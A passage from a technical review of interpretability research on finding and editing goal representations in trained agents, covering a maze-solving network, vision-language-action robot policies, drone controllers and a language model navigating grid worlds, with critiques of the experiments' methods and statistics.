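| Displace the old goal | An extra attraction beside the old one | Sometimes succeed |
| Leave the agent's beliefs about the world unchanged | A false belief | Untested |
| Work with values the network itself produces | An abnormal response to an abnormal signal | Resampling passes, but the single edit does not |

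The mouse has reached many squares where it never found cheese in training, but in each case the experimenter marked the square in channels that track cheese. This shows only that the mouse will seek cheese in new places. To pass the first test, an edit would have to make the mouse follow, say, a red gem from one maze to the next. That may be hard. Colognese probed the cheese-seeking network and found little sign that it tracks the gem, so it may hold no record of the gem's position that an edit could use.

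The evidence against a fixed route is better. The edit changes one number at one position, which cannot contain a list of turns, and the mouse still follows the corridors of whatever maze it is in. A simple reflex to go left would not produce such walks either. The remaining possibility is that the mouse passes through the target on its way to the corner. Because the mazes have no loops, a square on a side branch is never on the way to the corner, so a mouse that walks to one is not just heading for the corner. However, the edits work worst for squares far from the usual route. Mini and colleagues also scored only walks from the bottom-left corner, and the scores cover each walk only until the mouse reaches the target, so they do not record whether it stays there.

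The lack of loops also prevents the blocked-corridor test, because a wall across the only route to a square would make that square unreachable. An experimenter could open some walls to create loops and then block one of two routes, but the mouse never saw such mazes in training and might get lost even without an edit.

The third test requires an old goal that the edit could displace, but the researchers scored their edits in mazes without cheese. In individual examples, the mouse sometimes passes up visible cheese and sometimes goes to the top-right region instead of the target, so at least one old tendency can remain after the edit. A fairer comparison would put real cheese and the artificial target on different branches in many mazes and record where the mouse ends up.

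To run the fourth test, an experimenter could train a probe on a later layer to locate the cheese, then apply it while the edit was in place. If the probe's output placed the cheese at the artificial target, that would point to a false belief. If the output still matched the real position while the mouse walked elsewhere, the edit would look more like a change of goal. The result might well be mixed, because editing channel 55 leaves ten other channels marking the real cheese. Mini and colleagues report no such probe, but their other results suggest that the edit changes a belief. For example, subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as removing the cheese from the input image.

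The fifth test conflicts with the fourth. Resampling uses natural values, unlike the single edit, so it is better evidence of how the network normally works. But the network produces those values when the cheese really is somewhere else, so copying them reproduces the values that a mistaken perception would produce. A network that has only ever had one kind of target may have no natural values for a new goal.

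So the maze experiments are good evidence that the edits don't just replace a fixed route, but weak evidence that they don't create a false belief. The Heist offset has a similar problem, since it may only make the network act as if the agent already had the blue key.

### A test with a known answer

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) shows what a cleaner test would look like. It studies a network that observes other agents and predicts where they are heading. The network has separate channels for an agent's beliefs and desires. Halfway through an agent's path, the experimenters edit one of these channels and record which goal the network now predicts. They then give the simulated agent the same edited beliefs or desires and see which goal it pursues.

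The agent's new goal was among the network's top five predictions in 33% to 47% of cases, well above chance. Editing desires worked best. Editing beliefs worked less consistently. In one condition, changing a goal from open to closed in the belief channel did not reliably lower the network's predicted probability of that goal.

Even with separate channels built in, the two kinds of edit did not always have their intended effects. The experimenters could tell because they had written the simulator and could set its agents' beliefs and desires directly. Nobody specified the mouse's beliefs and desires, so the effect of an edit can't be checked against a known correct answer.

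### Whether there is a goal to find

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be determined objectively, either from behaviour or from inside the network. It concludes that measurements of goal-directedness show how well somebody's model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

Among behavioural methods, Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise a definition that says a system pursues an outcome to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming it optimises for that outcome. The definition fails for a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every walk is then equally good at reaching cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random perfectly fits the assumption that it optimises for reaching cheese. They think researchers could fix technical problems like this one.

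They see a deeper problem in deciding how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If the conditions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ describe one goal, adding a condition $p_{n+1}$ describes a narrower one. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour until the extra condition matters. During the maze agent's training, for example, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right region" predicted nearly the same walks.

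The uncertainty is greater when beliefs are unknown too. Smith and colleagues say that an observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can usually guess the third. People can often work out what an animal believes because they roughly know what it wants, such as food or safety, but they may know neither the beliefs nor the desires of a trained network. A mouse that walks to an empty square may want cheese and have a false belief about where the cheese is, or it may want to be on that square and have no false beliefs.

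Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a network does not necessarily help identify its goal, because different networks may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a single network may contain several such mechanisms. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the network. If cheese is the yellow thing in a maze, a mouse that searches only for something yellow is searching for cheese, even though nothing in its head represents cheese as such.

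Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance, and they infer from this that networks do not encode goals directly.

This inference is too strong. A network's weights determine all of its answers, so running it on examples from both tasks would show which one it solves, unless it solves both. The weights must therefore contain the information, even though the classifier failed to extract it. Extracting it may be hard because many different sets of weights give the same behaviour, as the thermostat example suggests. The maze researchers had an easier problem, because they looked for a target in the activations of one network and could check what they found by editing it.

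Another of their arguments fits the agents better. They cite research on real mice in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task instead of representing a particular goal. The Heist network may do something similar, because its activity rises each time the agent collects an object. The network might therefore work without the stored goal an experimenter would look for there.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching systems in realistic simulations, where researchers can observe features such as persistence without deciding what goal the system has. They acknowledge the objection that a simulation may become outdated as people find new uses for AI agents. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them.

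Smith and colleagues take a more permissive view, in which a system has a belief or goal to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system will do, even if the system has no explicit internal representation of it. They accept that some questions about beliefs and goals then have no answer. For example, someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

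On this view, an experimenter cannot definitively establish what an edited mouse wants, but can compare two descriptions by finding a maze in which they predict different moves. For example, "it seeks the gem" and "it seeks square B" predict different moves when the gem isn't on square B. Developers mostly need this kind of answer, because they want to know what an edited agent will do in untested situations. If two descriptions predict the same behavior in every possible situation, choosing between them has no practical consequences.

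### Networks trained on one kind of reward

The maze network may be such a case. Every reward the mouse received came from reaching cheese, so the network needed the cheese's position only to get there. One could describe its later layers as steering the mouse toward cheese or toward whatever place the earlier layers mark, and training gave the network no reason to distinguish the two.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVOKE*, a method for training language-model agents, explain why a single goal has this effect. In simplified form, they write the worth of an action $a$ in state $s$ under goal $g$ as

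$$J_g(s, a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, u_g(s, a, s')$$

where $T$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $u_g$ is how useful that result is for the goal. The effects of an action are the same whatever the goal, and only their usefulness changes. But if training shows each state with one goal, the agent can learn which action usually goes with which state, and need never separate $T$ from $u_g$.

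Guo and colleagues tested a language model with 3 billion parameters that plays text-based household games. Even before the model was trained on these games, a probe could predict from its activations what an action would do with over 97% accuracy, including when the same action had different results. On a network with random weights, accuracy was 65% to 68%. They then built 812 pairs of goals that required different actions in the same situation. After ordinary training on successful games, the model chose correctly under both goals in only 19.5% of pairs, and more than half of its errors were actions that suited the other goal. When they trained it to rank the same actions under different goals, such errors fell to 6.4% of its decisions.

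So a network can hold accurate beliefs about its actions and still choose them largely by habit. However, unlike the maze network, this model had learned a great deal from text before it encountered any games.

Theory also suggests that varied goals matter. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that performs well enough on diverse enough goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that act partly at random, although the model recovered from the latter is less accurate. The observer recovers the model by giving the agent different goals and comparing its actions. Nobody can give the mouse a different goal in this way, so these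 proofs do not show that its beliefs are separate from its goal.

The network's critic might partly solve this problem, because it uses the cheese's position to predict reward rather than to choose a move. An experimenter could place the mouse closer and closer to an artificial target and check whether the predicted reward rises. A rise would suggest that the edited network treats the target as cheese, as it would if it had a false belief about the cheese's location. But the critic learned from the same reward as the policy and shares most of its layers, so its predictions would provide little independent evidence.

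Suppose instead that an experimenter rewired the early layers so that red gems, and not cheese, activated all the channels that track cheese. The mouse would then seek gems from any starting point in any maze, at least as reliably as it had sought cheese. We could say that it had a new goal or that it mistook gems for cheese, and both descriptions would fit everything it can do in its game. We could tell them apart only if the mouse had some other use for cheese, such as carrying it to a second mouse that would refuse a gem.

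A better experiment would train a new mouse in mazes that always contain both cheese and a gem, with a coloured border indicating which one earns the reward. The network would then need both objects' positions whichever one it was seeking, and would have to represent the border's meaning separately. An experimenter could copy the activity that carries this meaning from a run where the border indicates the gem into a run where it indicates the cheese, using mazes where the two objects require different first moves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a similar precaution when it copies activations between runs with different goal positions. If the mouse then went to the gem wherever it was, while probes still located both objects correctly, a false belief about their positions could not explain the change.

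## Robot policies with up to seven billion parameters

Large robot policies already receive a written instruction that tells them the goal, much as the coloured border would show the mouse whether the cheese or the gem earned the reward. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot. Its activations must differ between instructions, as they must in the Craftax agent that receives a written goal.

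Experiments on these models can show whether the methods work at scale, but not what reward training does, because most of the models learn only from demonstrations. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it to imitate the recorded movements of experts (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*). Some developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. The largest model discussed here has seven billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the maze network.

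### From an instruction to a movement

Several studies examine π0.5, a model with about three billion parameters. Its vision-language part processes the images and the instruction. A smaller 18-layer network, the action expert, draws on that part to produce the next 50 movements at once. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten passes. OpenVLA-OFT, the seven-billion-parameter model, does both jobs in a single stack of layers.

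After training on demonstrations, such models complete over 90% of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. But *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites a benchmark in which moving the objects from their usual positions cuts π0.5's success rate from at least 92% to at most 38%. The robot may be seeking the right object but failing to handle it, or repeating a movement towards the object's usual position.

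### Injecting one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by resampling activations over a whole episode. They recorded the robot's activations at every step $t$ of a successful run of task A. Then they gave the robot task B and overwrote the activations at chosen layers $\ell$ with the recorded ones:

$$H^{B,(\ell)}_t \leftarrow H^{A,(\ell)}_t$$

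Suppose task A is to pick up a can of soup. If the recorded activations encode the goal of getting the soup, the robot should look for the soup wherever it is in scene B. If they encode a trajectory, the robot should repeat the movements from task A, even if they lead to an empty spot.

When both runs use the same scene, the soup is in the same place both times, so the two explanations predict the same behaviour. Grant and colleagues report that injection within one scene steers the robot towards the other task's object in every model they tested that has a separate part for generating movement. That would happen whether they had transplanted a goal or a path. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to move the object, as in the earlier test where the gem moves to another square.

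In the cross-task experiment, Grant and colleagues overwrote layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert. The robot's movements were closer to those of task A than to those of task B in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and it completed task B in 2.6%. They conclude that the activations hold a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

Most of these episodes are weaker evidence for that conclusion than the percentage suggests. About 1,600 seem to come from LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks that share one scene. The object from task A would then usually be in its old position, so a robot really seeking it would take much the same path.

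### How the override rate works

To score an injection, Grant and colleagues compare the edited robot's movement with its movements in normal runs of each task. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two movements point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\Delta = \cos(a^{\text{edited}}, a^{A}) - \cos(a^{\text{edited}}, a^{B})$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the movement is closer to task A. The main override rate leaves out ties, where $\Delta$ is between −0.05 and 0.05, and gives the share of the remaining cases that favour task A. The choice matters a great deal for some models:

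| Model | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% (from the velocity of the robot's hand) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (from the velocity of the robot's hand) |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

For X-VLA, 60% of steps were ties, so the near-perfect figure describes only a minority of its movements. GR00T's two figures also differ because one measures the robot's commands and the other measures the motion of its hand. Grant and colleagues advise against comparing models across these measures.

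A rate near 50% is hard to interpret. A robot that ignored the injection would score close to zero, but one that moved incoherently would be closer to task A about half the time. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same length into π0.5, the rate was 45.5% over 200 episodes. SmolVLA's 52.1% could therefore come partly from disruption. It is also an average of two very different rates, 78.6% for injecting into the action expert and 25.6% for injecting into the vision-language part.

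A high score also doesn't mean that the robot carried out task A. When the researchers shuffled the recorded steps, π0.5 still counted as following task A in 87% of episodes. A stricter check compares the whole path of the hand. By that measure, 87% of 338 π0.5 episodes were closer to task A, but only 46% were in the longest tasks.

### A displaced object on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e industrial robot arm, after training π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tasks. One task was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and another was to stack a grey block on a blue one. When they injected the block task while the instruction asked for the toy, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 runs. When they did the reverse, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 runs, and in the rest it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. The arm never switched tasks without injection,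 and it switched once in 48 runs when they injected random vectors.

They then moved the object 10–15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper and released there. The gripper closed on air if nothing was there and picked up the wrong block if another one was.

Here the injected activations clearly encoded a movement to a place rather than a search for an object, but the method largely guarantees this result. The researchers replaced the entire output of layers 16 and 17, which are the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (numbering starts at 0). This leaves the network almost nothing to compute afterward, so the camera images can hardly affect the movement. When the researchers also reused the random numbers from the recording, as they did on the real arm, a simulated check reproduced the recorded movement exactly.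 The experiment is therefore close to replaying a recorded movement, which would end at the recorded position whatever the policy's usual goal.

The unedited policy, given the original instruction, instead reached for the object in its new position. So on this arm it uses its cameras to find the object, although it may do so poorly in the simulated benchmarks.

The same problem complicates the comparison between models. In SmolVLA, the researchers could replace only part of what each layer passes on. They attribute SmolVLA's low override rate to the way the model interleaves its two parts, but this weaker edit could also explain it.

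Grant and colleagues tested partial injections, which mix the recorded activations with the current ones so that the live scene keeps some influence. They ran 35 episodes at each strength. At quarter strength, π0.5 followed task A in only 4 episodes, but its success at task B fell from 34 to 19. At half strength, it followed task A in 34. An injection too weak to redirect the robot reliably can therefore still damage its performance. These episodes come from LIBERO-Goal, so they do not show whether the robot would follow a displaced object under a half-strength injection.

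### Where the network selects the task

An edit that leaves the later layers free to use the images is a better candidate for changing a goal. Grant and colleagues tested such edits in scenes where the robot could do several things. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited one layer of the vision-language part at the filler's positions. For π0.5, they copied in the average activations from runs with the true instruction. They also tried adding one vector, the average difference in activations between runs with the instruction and runs with the filler.

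| What the robot received | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler and the best edit | 137/150 | 44/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Filler and a random edit | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler and another task's edit | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

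The edit worked in four of the five models. In π0.5, the single vector was enough for the robot to complete the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes. The vector worked in layers 2 and 5, after an earlier attempt in layers 9 and 13 had failed, so the network seems to process the instruction early. In SmolVLA, the single vector never worked, because each position carries a different part of the signal.

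This is the clearest case in these models of an edit that selects what the robot does while the network computes the movements as usual. The retargeting is still limited, because the edit uses recordings from the same scene to recreate the effect of an instruction the network can already follow. Grant and colleagues did not test whether the edit could override a competing instruction. They also did not move the objects, so they have not shown that it selects an object rather than a path. Adding the single vector while an object is out of place would combine the strengths of both experiments.

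Grant and colleagues infer that the vision-language part selects the task and the action expert generates the movement. Other evidence supports this. Injecting another task into SmolVLA's action expert made the robot reach for the wrong place, while injecting it into the vision-language part mostly made the robot stall. In π0.5, a probe identified the task with up to 76% accuracy from the vision-language part and up to 66% from the action expert, so the division is not sharp and the action expert also carries information about the task.

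That information may have little influence on what the robot does. The researchers found the 20 dimensions in the action expert's last layer that best distinguish four tasks, and replaced only the values in those dimensions with values from another task. In three of five pairs of tasks, the robot still completed its original task every time, and in a fourth it did so 67% of the time. Huang and Chang found a similar gap between information and influence in their shape-counting network.

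### How much the instruction matters

If the robot can infer its task from the scene, its instruction may have little effect on its behaviour. With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed 32% of the tasks in a part of LIBERO where the task is usually clear from the scene, but only 6% where several tasks were possible. OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% and 12%, respectively. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do the task, it still did so in 29 of 30 runs. Yet in every model that takes instructions, probes on late layers could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy.

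The object's name also seems to have little effect on where π0.5 reaches. When Grant and colleagues changed the name in the instruction but kept the scene the same, the hand's final position did not differ significantly. This is better evidence than the injections that π0.5 habitually goes to familiar places, because the network was not edited. But the result doesn't show whether the habit is triggered by the sight of a familiar scene or tied to fixed coordinates.

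Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, varied instructions in more detail. They used 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO and two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 (a later version of the GR00T model above). In some instructions they replaced a word with a synonym or a more general term. In others they reversed directions such as "left", named an object that wasn't in the scene, or removed the text. They then estimated how strongly each layer of the action expert carried the effect of the change.

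Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to empty instructions. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T the effect was about the same as replacing a noun with a synonym. A robot that searched for the named object should react strongly when that object is missing, so this result supports the idea that the models partly infer their target from the scene.

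Wulff and Cangelosi scored every prediction against the original demonstration, so they could detect that a reversed direction changed the movement, but not whether the robot would go the other way. They also relied mainly on attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of resampling without performing every replacement. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with real resampling in GR00T, but only 0.09 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign.

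### Steering speed, height and the choice of object

Some edits change how the robot carries out a task and leave the task itself alone. Häon and colleagues edited individual neurons in the feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of these models. Such a layer computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on the current input and $w_i$ is a fixed vector. Because these vectors belong to the same space as the network's output, the researchers could list the words that each one makes more probable. They chose neurons whose words concerned speed or height, and held their activations at a fixed value.

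In simulation, holding "fast" neurons at a high value made OpenVLA's hand move about 28% farther on average than holding "slow" ones. Häon and colleagues also tested a UR5 arm controlled by a relative of π0.5, which they had trained on demonstrations with varied speeds and heights. The "low" edit produced lower paths and the "slow" edit produced smaller steps, while the "high" and "fast" edits made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited movements, which the researchers compared with the movements each edit would have produced. The test therefore does not show whether the slower robot would still complete its task.

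Such edits can do less than their labels suggest. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes steering OpenVLA-OFT with a vector for approaching a particular mug. The vector changed the robot's path and speed, but the robot still went to the white mug it would have gone to anyway. An experimenter who measured only the distance to the intended mug might have mistaken this for a change of target.

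Other researchers have changed which object the robot chooses. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues (2026) did this in π0.5 with features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool the Heist study used to look for hidden goals. They gave the robot an empty instruction, so the edit didn't have to override a request. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) train a linear probe to read a quantity from the activations, then add the smallest vector that brings the reading into a chosen range, much as Taufeeque and colleagues did in Sokoban. Grant and colleagues report that this method changed π0.5's grip and its choice of object.

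Edits can also improve a robot's performance without changing its target, like the Sokoban edit that helped the agent solve more levels. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare activations from successful and failed runs, then weaken the directions that do not distinguish success. This raised the average success rate by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots.

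### Edits chosen by a trained controller

Most of these edits add a fixed vector or follow a fixed rule, but a robot may need different corrections at different moments, such as a small one in open space and a larger one near an obstacle. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares recent changes in one feature with those from 24 earlier runs, and edits the feature only when its history resembles that of a failed run. This improves success by about 10% relative to the unedited models.

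Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, instead train a second policy to choose the edits. The network they edit is much smaller than a vision-language-action model, but it did learn from reward. It flies eight small drones to assigned destinations in a simulated room while avoiding obstacles. They froze its weights, trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer of 30 activations, and selected the features that correlated most with the behaviour they wanted to change.

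At every step, the controller chooses two numbers for each selected feature $\ell_j$:

$$\ell'_j = m_j \ell_j + c_j$$

The factor $m_j$ strengthens or weakens the feature, and $c_j$ shifts it. The sparse autoencoder turns the edited features back into activations, and the frozen network computes the drone's action from them. The controller learns by PPO, with a reward for the new behaviour and penalties for crashes. Das and colleagues trained separate controllers for three behaviours and tested each in 1,000 simulated environments:

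| New behaviour | Measure | Unedited | Edited | Episodes without collision, unedited and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow set speeds | Error in metres per second | 0.322 | 0.085 | 99.0%, 98.7% |
| Fly in square formations | Relative error in distances | 0.280 | 0.086 | 99.5%, 98.5% |
| Avoid surveillance cameras | Sightings per episode | 3,597 | 1,151 | 99.1%, 96.5% |

Both numbers in the edit were useful. A controller that could only shift the features avoided the cameras nearly as well, but over half of its episodes included a collision. Editing only a few selected features also helped. When a controller edited all 30 activations directly, the drones' formation error rose to 0.797, which was worse than with no edit. Retraining the original network for formation flying resulted in more collisions and a formation error of 0.199. The researchers also ran the formation controller on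 four real drones without further training.

In most cases the drones still flew to their original destinations, so the edits mainly added a condition on how they got there. But in one room with dense camera coverage, camera avoidance displaced the original objective for some drones, which stopped short of their destinations and stayed out of sight.

However, that objective was in the controller. The original network never receives the cameras' positions, and the researchers found no direct representation of camera avoidance in its activations that they could edit. They gave camera information to the controller, which learned to use the network's flying skills to avoid the cameras. As with Bush's transplanted weights, each new behaviour required a new reward and more training. The method can redirect a trained agent without locating its goal, so it is useful for control but is little help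 in finding out what the agent was pursuing before.

Das and colleagues have not yet tried this on vision-language-action models. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to sequence models, which produce their output one piece at a time. Ordinary reinforcement learning explores by varying these pieces separately, which works badly if the reward comes only after a long series of correct choices. A model choosing at random among four options each time would make ten correct choices in a row about once in a million attempts.

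Kobayashi and colleagues instead reward a controller that acts on the model's internal activations, a method they call "internal RL". If one internal command can set off a long stretch of useful behaviour, the controller has far fewer choices to make. With three commands and four options for each, random choices would succeed once in 64 attempts. They report that the method learned from rare rewards where ordinary reinforcement learning failed. This suggests that a sequence model can contain behaviours that a controller can reuse for new goals, as Wentworth hoped would be possible with a general search process. But the controller has to learn which behaviours lead to reward, whereas a developer using Wentworth's method would only have to write in a target.

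## Language-model agents, whose goals are easier to read than to move

A language model can work as an agent if a program describes a situation to it in text, carries out the action it writes, and describes the result. Researchers can read roughly where such an agent is heading from its activations in a single layer. But in the most direct test so far, editing one layer never changed the agent's course, and the edits that did change it were nearly equivalent to rewriting the prompt.

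### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, navigate grid worlds. They showed the model the whole grid as rows of symbols, with "A" for the agent, "G" for the goal and "#" for a wall, and asked for the shortest route to G. The model wrote brief reasoning followed by a single move, then received the updated grid.

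The researchers used 300 grids, ranging from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model showed no sign of heading for one corner by habit, as the mouse did.

Keys do attract the agent, however. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still collected the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its few wasted moves took it towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. The Heist agent's preference for blue keys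 is similar. But the prompt for these grids also explained at length how keys and doors work, which alone might have drawn the agent to the key.

### A blurred map

A language model splits text into tokens and computes separate activations for each token at every layer. Arghal and colleagues laid out the grid so that each square was one token, but they instead probed activations from the last three tokens of the prompt, which only mark the start of the model's turn. Those activations can reflect the grid only if the network has carried the information over from the squares.

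The probe receives these activations together with the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether the square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lies outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produces a map. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer got about 70% of squares right, and 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe got 39.1% on the same grids, so the researchers infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

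That inference is doubtful, because a linear probe of this design could not draw such a map in any case. If $h$ is the set of activations, its score for answer $c$ at square $(x, y)$ has the form

$$s_c(x,y) = w_c \cdot h + a_c x + b_c y + k_c$$

For a given grid, the first term is the same at every square, so the probe can only divide the grid along straight lines into at most five areas, one for each answer. It could not mark scattered walls even if the activations held a perfect map in linear form. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

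The overall accuracy of the nonlinear probe is also hard to judge. The outer border is all wall in the example grids, and the border makes up a third of the squares in an 11×11 grid. A probe can classify those squares correctly from their coordinates alone, and the paper does not report how accurate a probe is without the activations.

The evidence is better for the goal, because the probe could not locate it from coordinates alone. The probe's best guess was on average less than two squares from the goal, even on 15×15 grids, where two random squares inside the grid are more than eight steps apart on average. The probe nearly always marked the true square as the goal, but it often marked several neighbours too. So the activations contain the goal's approximate position, while the probe recovers the walls less reliably.

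### Mistakes that fit the map

An agent with a blurred map might make mistakes because it is wrong about where things are, even though it is trying to reach the goal. To check for this, the researchers compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. Its moves were correct on the decoded map 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map.

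The maze experiments lacked this kind of evidence, which separates what an agent believes from what it is trying to do. But the agent's moves fitted the real grid even better, at about 87% on average. When a move disagreed with the decoded map, it was usually correct on the real grid. The decoded map is therefore an imperfect account of the information the agent acts on, possibly because the probe misses some of it.

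The figure of 57.9% also needs a baseline. In an open room, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal. If the probe puts the goal in the wrong place, a mistaken move will often lead toward that place even if something else caused the mistake. Comparing the agent's mistakes with maps decoded from other grids of the same size would show how often this happens by chance.

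The researchers also allowed for the blur by considering the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions for the agent and the goal. The share of moves that fitted the decoded maps then rose above the share that fitted the real grid. This is weak evidence, because almost any move will fit at least one combination of positions if enough are considered.

### What reasoning does to the map and the plan

The probe's accuracy at decoding the map fell from 75% to 60% when it used activations from the end of the model's written reasoning, and it also became worse at finding the goal.

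Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict the next ten moves at once. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those recorded after it (random guessing would give 25%). The probe did slightly better with the earlier activations at predicting the first five moves together, getting all five right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. They conclude that reasoning shifts what the activations encode from the layout and the longer route towards the next move.

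Reasoning may also move some of this information out of the probed activations. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually chosen a move, and it can attend to the reasoning text when it answers. The activations at the few tokens after the reasoning therefore don't need to encode the whole map, or even the move. This would explain why the probe still missed the first move a third of the time.

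### Moving the goal in the activations

To test whether the agent uses the positions that the probes decode, the researchers resampled activations between pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the goal or the agent. They kept pairs where the grids had no correct move in common and the agent had chosen correctly in both. If the replaced activations carried the position that the agent acts on, its move should switch.

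They replaced activations at four places: all the grid's tokens, only the squares that differed, the tokens just before the reasoning, and the tokens just after it. At each place they edited layer 7, 15 or 23 alone, or every layer at once. Editing a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Editing every layer did, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. In 144 control runs, where the correct move was the same in both grids, the move stayed the same, so the edits did not simply disrupt the model.

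The gap between reading the goal and using it to change the agent's behavior was clearest at layer 15. The probe could locate the goal from that layer's activations at the end of the prompt, but replacing those activations had no effect on the agent.

Some of the 456 failures are uninformative, though. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so layer 23 is the last one if numbering starts at 0. A token's activations in the last layer are used only to predict the next token, so replacing them across the grid could not have changed the move, whatever they contained. Failures at the tokens after the reasoning may be uninformative for a different reason, since the model's written reasoning may still name the original move.

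The failures at layer 7 are more informative. Replacing that layer's activations across the grid also changes what every higher layer computes there, so later tokens could get the goal's original position only through the first few layers, and evidently that was enough. The probes already found the goal's position at layer 7, so the network may well pass it on early and in several places. Replacing the activations of the first eight layers together, and then only those of the layers above them, would test this.

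Smaller models trained on navigation alone may be easier to analyze than GPT-OSS-20B, which learned from a wide range of text and for which navigating a grid is a minor use. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* used causal interventions to examine a map-like representation in a GPT-2 model trained to predict random walks. Models trained to find shortest paths learned a fundamentally different algorithm.

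### Why replacing every layer resembles a new prompt

The successful edits follow almost directly from how a language model works. Each layer computes a token's activations from those of the same token and all earlier ones in the layer below. For token $t$ at layer $\ell$,

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Suppose an experimenter replaces the activations of every grid token, at every layer, with those from the run where the goal is elsewhere. The instructions before the grid are the same in both runs, so tokens after the grid receive exactly what they would have received if the prompt had contained the other grid, except that the first layer may still receive the original symbols. The model should therefore make the move it made on the other grid, wherever and however it represents the goal.

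Replacing the activations in every layer at the token just before the answer copies a decision instead. Those activations include whatever the network has computed about its next output, so the edited run repeats the answer from the run they were copied from. The robot injections had the same weakness. When the researchers replaced the activations in the last layers, the arm repeated a recorded movement.

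The two successes therefore confirm that the model acts on the grid in its prompt, which was not in doubt, but they do not locate a goal representation inside the model. Editing the grid's tokens has practically the same effect as changing the observation, so it hardly counts as retargeting. The single-layer edits could have provided better evidence, but none of them worked.

### Goals from the prompt and goals from training

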